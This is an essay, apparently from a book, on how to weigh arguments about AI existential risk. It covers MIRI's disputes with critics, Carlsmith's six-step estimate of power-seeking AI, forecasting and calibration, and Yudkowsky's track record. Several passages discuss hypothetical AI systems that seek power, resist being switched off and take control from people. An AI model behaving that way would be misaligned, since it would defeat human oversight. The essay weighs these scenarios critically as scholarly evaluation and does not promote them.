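Yudkowsky addressed Karnofsky's objection directly, arguing that a tool has hidden dangers too. The program must choose which plan to show and how to explain it, and a badly specified rule for choosing could do harm without the program acting. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and very near. The patient's despair then makes the prediction come true.

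Yudkowsky next answered the charge of negligence. He considered it unfair to blame the institute for not discussing tools, since eminent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of them as the obvious solution either. He then argued that comparing such designs takes specialists like those the institute hoped to employ. He may have been right, but to accept this argument, Karnofsky would have had to rely on the expertise of people whose competence he had just questioned.

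The two men continued their exchange in the comments. Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise by turning AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, into a tool. Yudkowsky explained that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs and might represent the world in a way no person could read. Karnofsky restated this objection in his own words before replying that ordinary software often makes complicated calculations understandable. They ended up disagreeing about whether ordinary software was a fair comparison.

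Muehlhauser found it harder to restate Karnofsky's view. He claimed that the first objection depended on the one about tools. Karnofsky denied it, and Muehlhauser conceded that they were talking past each other. Two years later, *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) begins with Muehlhauser admitting that he had guessed Karnofsky's views wrongly the last time and asking Karnofsky to explain them.

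The institute also changed its practices. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser described comprehensive changes already under way, including hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books. In 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, made technical research its main work. By October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's staff were organising research workshops and Yudkowsky planned to write up a list of open problems as quickly as possible.

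Karnofsky can't take credit for all of this. As he had noticed, the institute's new leaders were already working on some of his complaints. But the move to research did address his complaint that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or theory.

### Outside reviewers

In 2016 MIRI submitted to a much stricter test. Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant and found MIRI's work hard to judge, so it organised a review of five recent papers or results that MIRI considered among its best. They addressed abstract problems, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

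MIRI nominated the papers, but Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. They were four of its own technical advisors and eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the team then met for a day to compare impressions. The fifth result got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

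Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper, on programs that reason about proofs, impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safe. They thought it especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the method that today's leading systems use.

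In MIRI's response (2016), its director, Nate Soares, called the criticisms generally reasonable. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) goes through 24 extracts from the reviews. One reviewer had found several problems in a proof and said that nobody could treat the results as established, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. Another reviewer said that the same paper added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

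He continued to defend the value of the research. He agreed that practical AI would probably not work by proving theorems, but he thought that studying simple logical cases would reveal what good reasoning requires. He also suggested that MIRI and the advisors had different priorities because he was more pessimistic about making AI safe without a deep theory of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. This was more useful than repeating his conclusion because it let the advisors say which points they rejected.

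Soares had also written down what he expected before seeing the reviews. MIRI thought reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without a lot of further discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the lukewarm verdict was nearly uninformative, like Pat Modesto's test that everybody fails. But an organisation that says this can explain away almost any bad review. To his credit, Soares attached percentages, and some of his expectations proved wrong. He had given the paper on proofs only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

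The funding decision only loosely reflected the verdict. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and instead recommended $500,000, in a grant that Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates to August 2016. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything included its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in describing the problem, and the time the staff had spent on the review.

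In October 2017, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which outsiders had not been able to examine in 2016. The researcher was already interested in AI safety, however, and Open Philanthropy's advisors remained sceptical on balance. The grant therefore shows that Open Philanthropy saw a worthwhile chance that MIRI's work would prove very valuable, but does not show that MIRI had persuaded its critics.

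### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky made his largest concession long before these exchanges. He had wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it. He later concluded that intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, and that the machine he had been planning could have destroyed the world.

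He described all this in a series of essays in 2008 and harshly criticized his younger self. He had changed his mind even though he had built an institute and recruited donors around the opposite view. Neither James Smith nor Velikovsky ever did anything like this.

By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly, and mainly because of his own doubts. No critic seems to have beaten him in an argument. The change was also limited at first. He moved from wanting to build an AI quickly to wanting to make the theory safe before building one. The 2003 page for aspiring programmers was still meant to recruit people to build an AI, and in 2012 Karnofsky was still criticising the institute for wanting to build one. Yudkowsky didn't publicly call for everyone to stop until the 2020s.

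The reversal shows that he could abandon a belief at great personal sacrifice. It is weaker evidence of how he has treated objections to the belief that replaced it.

### The case against

The philosopher David Thorstad has complained on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that much influential writing about AI risk appeared in blog posts, forum discussions and reports from the movement's own institutes, without academic peer review. The complaint fits the Singularity Institute's early years well. Open Philanthropy says that before 2013 the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run a conference. Readers' comments are no substitute for peer review, because an author can ignore them and most of the readers are there because they like the author.

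The complaint is less true of MIRI's later work. The paper on proofs appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) mentions another paper, which solved an old problem in game theory. MIRI researchers and one of the institute's associates presented it at a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty. But a correct theorem in game theory does not show that advanced AI is dangerous, and peer reviewers at such conferences would not have checked whether it is.

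Peer review is also difficult when no established field studies the question. Open Philanthropy had money and good contacts and still found few people clearly qualified to assess MIRI's research. This only partly excuses the early lack of peer review, because the argument touched on economics, computer science and philosophy, which all had journals.

A more serious criticism is that some replies fault the critic instead of the objection. Karnofsky long withheld his doubts because he assumed they came from a layman's ignorance, and several of the institute's supporters had told him so. He changed his mind after talking at length with supporters and with well-informed people outside the group. Critics do sometimes misunderstand, but telling them so in place of an answer is a warning sign, since Smith could have said the same to Hamilton.

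Defenders reply that critics were often the first to refuse to engage. GiveWell's remark about people laughing off the subject supports them, and it came from someone who did not want to fund the institute. Nobody can restate a critic's objection if the critic only laughs. Muehlhauser also sought out sceptics, and in 2012 he published long conversations with AI researchers who disagreed with the institute, such as Pei Wang.

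The defence explains why the record of engagement is thin in the early years. It can't excuse poor replies to people who knew the advocates' work, such as Karnofsky, who had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. The advocates were also partly to blame for the silence. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive, or afraid that working on safety would associate them with MIRI.

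### Replies to reviewers in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They prepared for much of the criticism by publishing a long online supplement that answers common objections.

Some of the most pointed reviews came from people who took the danger seriously. Clara Collier, an editor at *Asterisk* magazine, and the philosopher Will MacAskill complained that the book's case had changed too little in response to a decade of progress in deep learning. The founders of the AI company Mechanize, who are much less worried, objected that it offered almost no empirical evidence.

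Max Harms, a colleague at MIRI, replied to Collier in detail. She thought the book's case depended on sudden self-improvement, and he argued that it does not. This is a proper answer, because she can drop that premise and check whether the conclusion still follows. Defenders of the book replied to Mechanize that nobody can run experiments on superhuman machines before they exist. That is true, but by 2025 researchers had years of evidence about how training shapes the behaviour of AI systems, and a reviewer could reasonably ask how the book's argument fitted that evidence.

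Yudkowsky and Soares did not withdraw any of the book's main claims. They may have been right not to, as Wegener was about continental drift, but Wegener had told his readers which part of his case had failed. Yudkowsky's contempt for people who disagree with him also made matters worse, and some who share his fears have said they find it hard to take.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI

The three have different records, and a listener who treated them as one group would misjudge at least two of them.

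Bostrom's engagement with critics is the most conventional. He published in philosophy journals, where editors chose the reviewers. In *Superintelligence* he discussed the idea of building AI as a tool and argued that it might not be safe, because a powerful enough search for solutions could find dangerous ones that its designers had not foreseen. Readers could compare that argument with Karnofsky's proposal. Bostrom's warning that many of the book's points were probably wrong is less impressive as a concession, because he didn't say which points, and a crank could easily give the same warning.

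Yudkowsky replied to critics for decades and once reversed a position he had a great deal to lose by abandoning. He seldom submitted his main arguments to reviewers he had not chosen. Since the reversal he has become more confident of disaster, and no critic has persuaded him to make a comparable admission about that prediction. He looks much less like Velikovsky than his tone suggests, but on the central question he gives a listener less to judge by than Wegener did.

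MIRI has the strongest evidence of the three in its favour, because it let a sceptical funder choose the judges and then answered them in public. But it became less open in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared that some results might speed up dangerous AI. The fear may have been sincere and even correct, but the policy kept critics from examining the work. Two years later MIRI said that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed, which outsiders could hardly have found out for themselves.

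## Quantitative and checkable claims

William Rowan Hamilton could refute James Smith with a short proof because Smith had given a specific number. If Smith had said only that mathematicians misunderstood the circle, Hamilton would have had nothing to disprove. Anyone who can follow a calculation can also repeat it and find mistakes, whatever they think of its author. Numbers also show how far off a claim was. If the temperature rises three degrees, someone who predicted a rise of one degree was wrong, but less wrong than someone who predicted cooling.

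Cranks like numbers too. Smith and la Frainaye each claimed an exact value for π. People who praise a claim for being quantitative often treat four different properties as one.

| Property | What it means | A claim that has it and little else |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Nearby values would make the claim false | "The chance of disaster is 73.2%", with no reasons |
| Derived | The result follows from stated assumptions, which others can change | "If each machine designs one twice as good, ten steps give a factor of about 1,000" |
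| Dated | The claim has a time limit | "Something terrible will happen by 2030" |
| Checkable beforehand | Something observable should happen before the main event | "The ground will swell before the volcano erupts" |

The last property matters most when the main event is a catastrophe, because confirmation would come too late to help. Precision matters least. A discussion published by the Future of Life Institute contrasts it with calibration, which means that about 90% of the things a forecaster gives a 90% chance come true. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question may be well calibrated but uninformative, while one who is always 99% sure sounds informative and misleads people.

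### A steam engineer's calculation

Guy Callendar was a steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time. He had a certificate in mechanics and mathematics from a London college, according to Physics Today's *Guy Callendar*. Callendar (1938) estimated in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years, and that three quarters of it was still there. The gas absorbs heat from the ground and sends some of it back down. He used measurements of that absorption to calculate that the extra gas was warming the surface by 0.003°C a year. He then averaged temperature records from around the world and found warming of 0.005°C a year, so carbon dioxide could account for roughly three fifths of it.

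He expected a cool reception. Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* quotes his opening remark that few scientists would admit that human activity could influence anything on so vast a scale. Sir George Simpson, who was soon to head the Royal Meteorological Society, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". He also hinted, according to Nautilus, that Callendar was not an expert. The society's journal nevertheless printed the paper, with the meteorologists' objections at the end. One of them wanted to know more about how carbon moves between the air and the sea. Callendar replied that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and he had no room for them. (Cranks give this answer as well.)

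Archer and Pierrehumbert's *The Sky is Rising!* (2011) goes through Callendar's calculation step by step, which is possible only because he showed each step. His carbon dioxide readings were close to those that scientists later took from old air trapped in ice. He underestimated emissions, so he calculated that 75% of them stay in the air, when the share is nearer 50%. He left out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. He also assumed that people would keep burning fuel at a constant rate, but emissions grew exponentially. He therefore forecast only 0.39°C of warming for the twenty-first century, roughly a third of what has already happened.

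Callendar's temperature record has lasted better. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, found that it agreed remarkably well with modern analyses, and the IPCC's *Figure 1.8* shows his 1938 curve, from 147 weather stations, beside a recent reconstruction. But Simpson had a point, because Archer and Pierrehumbert explain that the human effect did not rise above natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar was right that carbon dioxide warms the Earth, but probably wrong to think he had already observed that warming.

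The forecast had all four properties, and people could check it decades before the warming became serious. The number was badly off, like Wegener's rate for Greenland, but later researchers learned from the error which assumption to change.

### Measuring the Great Pyramid

Charles Piazzi Smyth had far better credentials than Callendar. He was Astronomer Royal for Scotland, and in 1865 he and his wife Jessie spent months at Giza measuring the Great Pyramid. The Royal Society of Edinburgh gave him a medal for this work. He believed that God had guided the builders and that they had recorded scientific knowledge in the pyramid's dimensions. He thought their unit was a "pyramid inch" of 1.001 British inches, and that 25 of these made a sacred cubit. He took each side of the base to be about 9,140 British inches long. Dividing that length by the sacred cubit gives 365.24, the number of days in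 a year.

The archaeologist Flinders Petrie, whose father admired the theory, surveyed the pyramid again in the early 1880s and found that each side was about 9,069 inches long. The same division gives a year of 362.4 days.

But the theory would have been worthless even if the measurement had been right, because Smyth could choose his unit and which lengths to compare with which facts. Suppose a searcher has 50 lengths, which make 1,225 pairs. If he compares the ratio of each pair with 20 interesting numbers, and each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing closely, about 24 will agree by accident. Martin Gardner demonstrated this kind of search on the Washington Monument in the book that lists the signs of a crank. He found one five after another, beginning with the monument's height of 555 feet 5 inches.

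Petrie's survey does confirm one of the famous matches: the perimeter of the Great Pyramid's base divided by twice its height is very close to π. But Egyptian builders measured a slope by how far the face moved inwards for each cubit of height. If they chose 5½ palms for every cubit of seven palms, the ratio is 22/7 whether or not they had π in mind.

Callendar had much less freedom to choose his inputs. They came from fuel statistics, physics laboratories and weather stations, and the people who collected them were not trying to prove that the world was warming. A listener who can't follow a derivation can still ask whether its author could have chosen the assumptions after seeing what answer they gave.

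### Dates for the machine, words for the danger

Before 2015, the central claim about AI risk was conditional on a machine far more capable than people. Nobody could test the claim directly because no such machine existed. A conditional claim can still include numbers, as Callendar's forecast did, though it depended on how much fuel people burned. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly used words to explain why a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. They rarely put a probability on each step or predicted how weaker machines would behave if the argument was right.

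Several people have predicted when advanced AI would arrive. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. In 1998 Nick Bostrom argued that one would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's computing power and the growth in computer speeds. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

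A listener could have accepted all of these dates and still thought the machine would be harmless. Legg was much vaguer about the danger. When the interviewer asked how likely human-level AI was to cause human extinction, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. That was probably the honest answer, but a critic could check very little of it.

By 2017 Yudkowsky was refusing to give dates on principle. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks that people can. He wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave the building without looking foolish. He expected the signs of AGI to remain arguable until the end, like the smoke. Inventors had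 misjudged even their own inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

Yudkowsky also described a test he had set for a panel of eminent AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs got 50 to 60% right, and he was confident that none would reach 80 or 90%. Within months, programs had reached about 70%.

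It was a good question, because people who know what will be impossible in thirty years should know something about the next two. Since he was confident about what a superhuman machine would do to humanity, the researchers could likewise have asked him what was the most modest thing his theory ruled out in the machines of 2017. His forecast that no undeniable sign would precede AGI was safe, because a few prominent sceptics are enough to make any sign deniable.

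### Should a deep theory have made predictions already?

In a written conversation in 2021, Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what successful advance predictions expected utility theory had made. The theory describes an agent that multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought that any machine able to solve many new problems would end up planning more or less this way, which was part of why he expected disaster.

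Yudkowsky replied that a deep theory mostly predicts things people already know. Evolutionary psychology, for example, is the only theory of the mind that specifically predicts that people enjoy sex, though a sceptic will call that common sense. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. He considered the Apollo programme better evidence than anything in economics, because human brains had worked out how to reach the Moon even though they had evolved for the savanna.

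Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts for something. But people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits existing data, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Deep theories also tend to be useful in unexpected places. Evolution has led to many novel predictions. So has probability theory, through results like the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could take credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, which seemed too easy to him.

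Yudkowsky also argued that natural selection and human beings were the only two past examples to learn from, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would rely on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks on, less confidently than he would with a map. If the subject had been thermodynamics, he said, he would have told Ngo that perpetual motion machines don't work. It is hard to tell how much less confident he was here. When Ngo asked for the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said he probably wouldn't publish a number if he had one, then said the chance was under 10%.

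He did make one prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. If engineers train a large network until it can solve many novel problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers could test that on systems far too weak to be dangerous. But he qualified it with "by default, usually, roughly", so the two men would first have had to agree on what to measure. He also expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, which was easier to check. This gives an order of events without a date, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides near Phoenix, so checking it still depended a good deal on what counted as commercialising them.

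In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that nothing in particular came to mind, and that he usually could not predict such things from his model of the future. He credited Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction about systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model.

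In the comments, dxu defended Yudkowsky by analogy with the conservation of energy, which follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics. Someone who understands the connection, dxu argued, can reject a perpetual motion machine without waiting for new predictions, and a critic has to find a fault in the derivation. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people also have grand theories that link AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic, and these can usually "predict" most outcomes unless somebody specifies their predictions in advance. A third commenter conceded that a crackpot would reason in the same way, but thought that people with a record like Yudkowsky's should trust their intuitions anyway. Ngo didn't object to that, but he was asking what everybody else should believe when they didn't have time to absorb those intuitions.

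Ngo's argument is stronger for anyone in the listener's position. The physics example even supports it, because experimenters had tested the conservation of energy for decades before Emmy Noether proved its connection to symmetry in 1918. Yudkowsky may still have been right about how powerful machines would plan.

### Foreseeing an outcome without its date

In a related reply, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that some outcomes are easy to foresee although their timing is not. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. A person who buys one lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing which numbers will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each molecule goes. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the book's online supplement (If Anyone Builds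 It), adds the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. He wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years.

Simple arithmetic shows why the ice cube is a fair example. Melting 20 grams of ice at 0°C takes about 6,700 joules. A glass holding 200 grams of water at 80°C would give off about 67,000 joules in cooling to freezing point, ten times as much. Stirring changes how long the melting takes but not the result. But 200 grams of ice in 200 grams of water at 5°C would mostly survive, at least until the room warmed it, because the water could melt only about 13 grams. So the forecast has no date, but it is based on measured quantities and a well-tested law, and anyone can work out the conditions under which it would fail.

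Szilard's idea could also be tested by measurement. A chain reaction grows if the neutrons from each split atom go on to split, on average, more than one other atom. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that uranium released about two neutrons for each atom split. Other laboratories could repeat the experiment years before there was a bomb. The result didn't prove that a bomb would work, since many neutrons might escape or be absorbed without splitting another atom.

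The case about superhuman AI needs an equivalent. Its supporters often argue that only a tiny share of possible goals would leave room for people, so a machine whose goals nobody controls will almost certainly have bad ones. The odds in a lottery are known because the draw is random, but training does not draw goals at random, and nobody has measured how likely it is to produce each kind in a superhuman machine. Quirk wants people to stop building such machines and agrees that they could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that they would decide to. He also thought the physics comparison hinted at the certainty of a natural law. Less sympathetic reviewers objected to the premises more generally. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* described the case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments", and Kraus (2025) titled a review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled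 Questions*.

The supplement shows that dates are hard to predict. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. But the difficulty of predicting dates is no evidence that the outcome is easy to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares could point to these misses only because the forecasters had given numbers.

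### Six guesses multiplied together

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to quantify the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
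| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

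The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points would give about 2%, and raising each by ten points would give 12%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance of something that has never happened. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%. Among the outside reviewers Open Philanthropy asked for figures, Soares put the danger above three in four, and David Thorstad put it far below one in 100,000.

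Yudkowsky objects to such estimates more generally, because people who list many steps and avoid extreme probabilities for any of them will get a low overall probability almost whatever the subject. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes full account of the earlier steps, but people find that hard. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start.

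Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he distrusted another Open Philanthropy estimate, which used comparisons with the human brain to calculate how much computation AGI would need. He pointed out that brains and computers use such different amounts of energy that nobody could derive one figure from the other, and he thought the same was probably true of computation. That estimate at least started from measurements. Carlsmith had nothing like them for his third step, so his 40% is a considered guess. The 5% can't be better founded than that guess, and readers who quote it alone get a precise number without the reasoning behind it.

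The estimate is more useful when its steps are shown. A reader who finds the total absurd has to decide which step is wrong, and two readers who disagree can find the step where they differ. Some of the steps can also be checked before the catastrophe. The first two are about technology and business, and enough people would survive a trillion dollars of damage to measure it. The third is the hardest to check, because a method that keeps weak machines safe might fail on stronger ones. The early advocates had also offered the fewest numbers for that step.

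## Track records

A listener who can't judge a forecast can still check how the forecaster's earlier ones turned out. Someone who has often been right about a subject when others were wrong probably knows something about it.

### Keeping score

A fair score counts every forecast a person made, as they worded it before the event, and compares each one with what other people were saying at the time. Forecasters who choose which predictions to count will choose the ones that came true, and those who reword them afterwards can turn a miss into a hit. The comparison matters because some forecasts are easy. Nearly everyone in 2000 expected computers to be faster by 2010, so being right about that doesn't set a forecaster apart.

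When forecasts come with probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error is the gap between that number and the stated probability, and the score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better. Suppose two people forecast the same two events:

| | Event A, which happened | Event B, which did not | Brier score |
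|---|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | said 90%, error² 0.01 | said 80%, error² 0.64 | 0.325 |
| Cautious forecaster | said 60%, error² 0.16 | said 40%, error² 0.16 | 0.16 |

Someone who answered 50% both times, claiming no knowledge of either event, would score 0.25. The bold forecaster was almost perfect about event A but still scored worse, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

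The Brier score, where lower is better, also makes exaggeration a bad strategy. A forecaster who believes something is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound impressive raises the expected score to 0.30.

Two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, so they get hundreds of results a year. People who forecast the effects of superhuman AI may not get a single clear result in their working lives. On a neglected question, nobody has the job of recording what everyone predicted, so admirers collect the hits and critics collect the misses. If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and those are the ones whose forecasts people will remember.

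The few early results are usually about something related, such as another technology or a smaller step in the same one. So the listener also has to decide how far skill in one subject carries over to another.

### Linus Pauling's vitamins

A strong track record in one field is sometimes a very poor guide to someone's claims in another. Linus Pauling correctly worked out one of the basic shapes of protein molecules in 1951 and won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds. In 1970 he published a book recommending large doses of vitamin C against the common cold. Later trials found that regular doses don't prevent colds in most people, though they shorten colds slightly.

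His claims about cancer did worse. In 1976 Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying patients who took vitamin C had lived, on average, more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients in hospital records. Nobody had assigned the patients at random, so the groups might have differed from the start. The Mayo Clinic then ran randomised trials and found no benefit. Pauling blamed the first failure on earlier chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened the patients' immune systems. The clinic repeated the trial on patients who had not had chemotherapy, again found nothing, and Pauling rejected that result too. (Cameron had begun with injections, which raise the level in the blood much further than pills do, so some researchers still study them. Pauling was also telling healthy people to swallow the stuff by the gram.)

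In chemistry, Pauling could train his instincts by comparing proposed structures with X-ray measurements. He had no comparable training in judging whether a vitamin improves survival, an effect that is much harder to see because patients differ so much. He was also wrong in his own field when he insisted in the 1980s that quasicrystals, solids with an orderly pattern that never repeats, did not exist. Dan Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering them.

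By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's success with Harry Potter fan fiction is almost no evidence of how accurate his AI forecasts are. His forecasts about other dangerous technologies are much closer to the subject.

### Garfinkel's review

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed part of Yudkowsky's track record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Yudkowsky had recently published an essay treating human extinction from AI as virtually certain, and Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were frightened because of who had written it. He argued that Yudkowsky's record was at best fairly mixed, and that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

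Garfinkel's clearest example concerns nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, possibly destroying the planet, so he wanted superhuman AI to come first. Garfinkel understands that this was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than his contemporaries, but his date was not wildly different from theirs. He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made nanotechnology famous, was then suggesting 2013.

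In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the institute's own small team to build an AI that would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge recalled in *The Technological Singularity* (2010) that he had said in 1993 he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky's best guess was near the early end of that range. He was unusual in believing that a handful of people at a new institute would do it.

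Garfinkel's third main example comes from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. A few programmers would add some deep insights to what others had published and write a self-improving program. It would need little computing power and could take over soon afterwards. Hanson asked whether he meant that the economy might grow by a factor of 100 billion billion (twenty orders of magnitude) in a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point.

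Garfinkel found the support for this surprisingly weak. Besides his comparison of people with chimpanzees, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte and that the brain didn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system. But a short program can need an enormous amount of computing to run or train, so a small genome doesn't show that a small team with cheap machines could manage it.

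Two more examples are weaker because they depend on accepting Garfinkel's side of an ongoing argument. He thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive when they still had large gaps, and had relied too much on theorems about rational choice to predict how AI systems would behave.

He called the review's examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He hadn't read some of the works in full, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. The review is therefore not a track record by the standard of counting every forecast. But it does show that Yudkowsky has made some bad, confident forecasts about dangerous technology, and a few such examples are enough to refute the claim that his record is nearly spotless.

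### Does a forecast at twenty still count?

Yudkowsky's two clearest failed predictions date from his early twenties or before. One commenter compared raising them to criticising someone's old school essays. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. The old prediction was also strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

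Yudkowsky has disowned his early work. His website told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) carries a note that much of it had become obsolete since July 2000, though the note is about his plans for building AI, not his predicted dates. In 2021 he made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected superhuman AI by about 2020 and a war with nanotechnology before 2015. He explained that almost nobody in his circle put probabilities on forecasts in 1999, and gave his younger self credit for being wrong so plainly that he could notice it.

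A forecast stays on someone's record even after they disown it, but learning from it should make their next one better. Garfinkel looked for a place where Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology scare had taught him about predicting disasters, and didn't find one. The joke about the teenager is an admission that the dates were wrong, but it does much less to explain why a clever person had been so sure of the danger.

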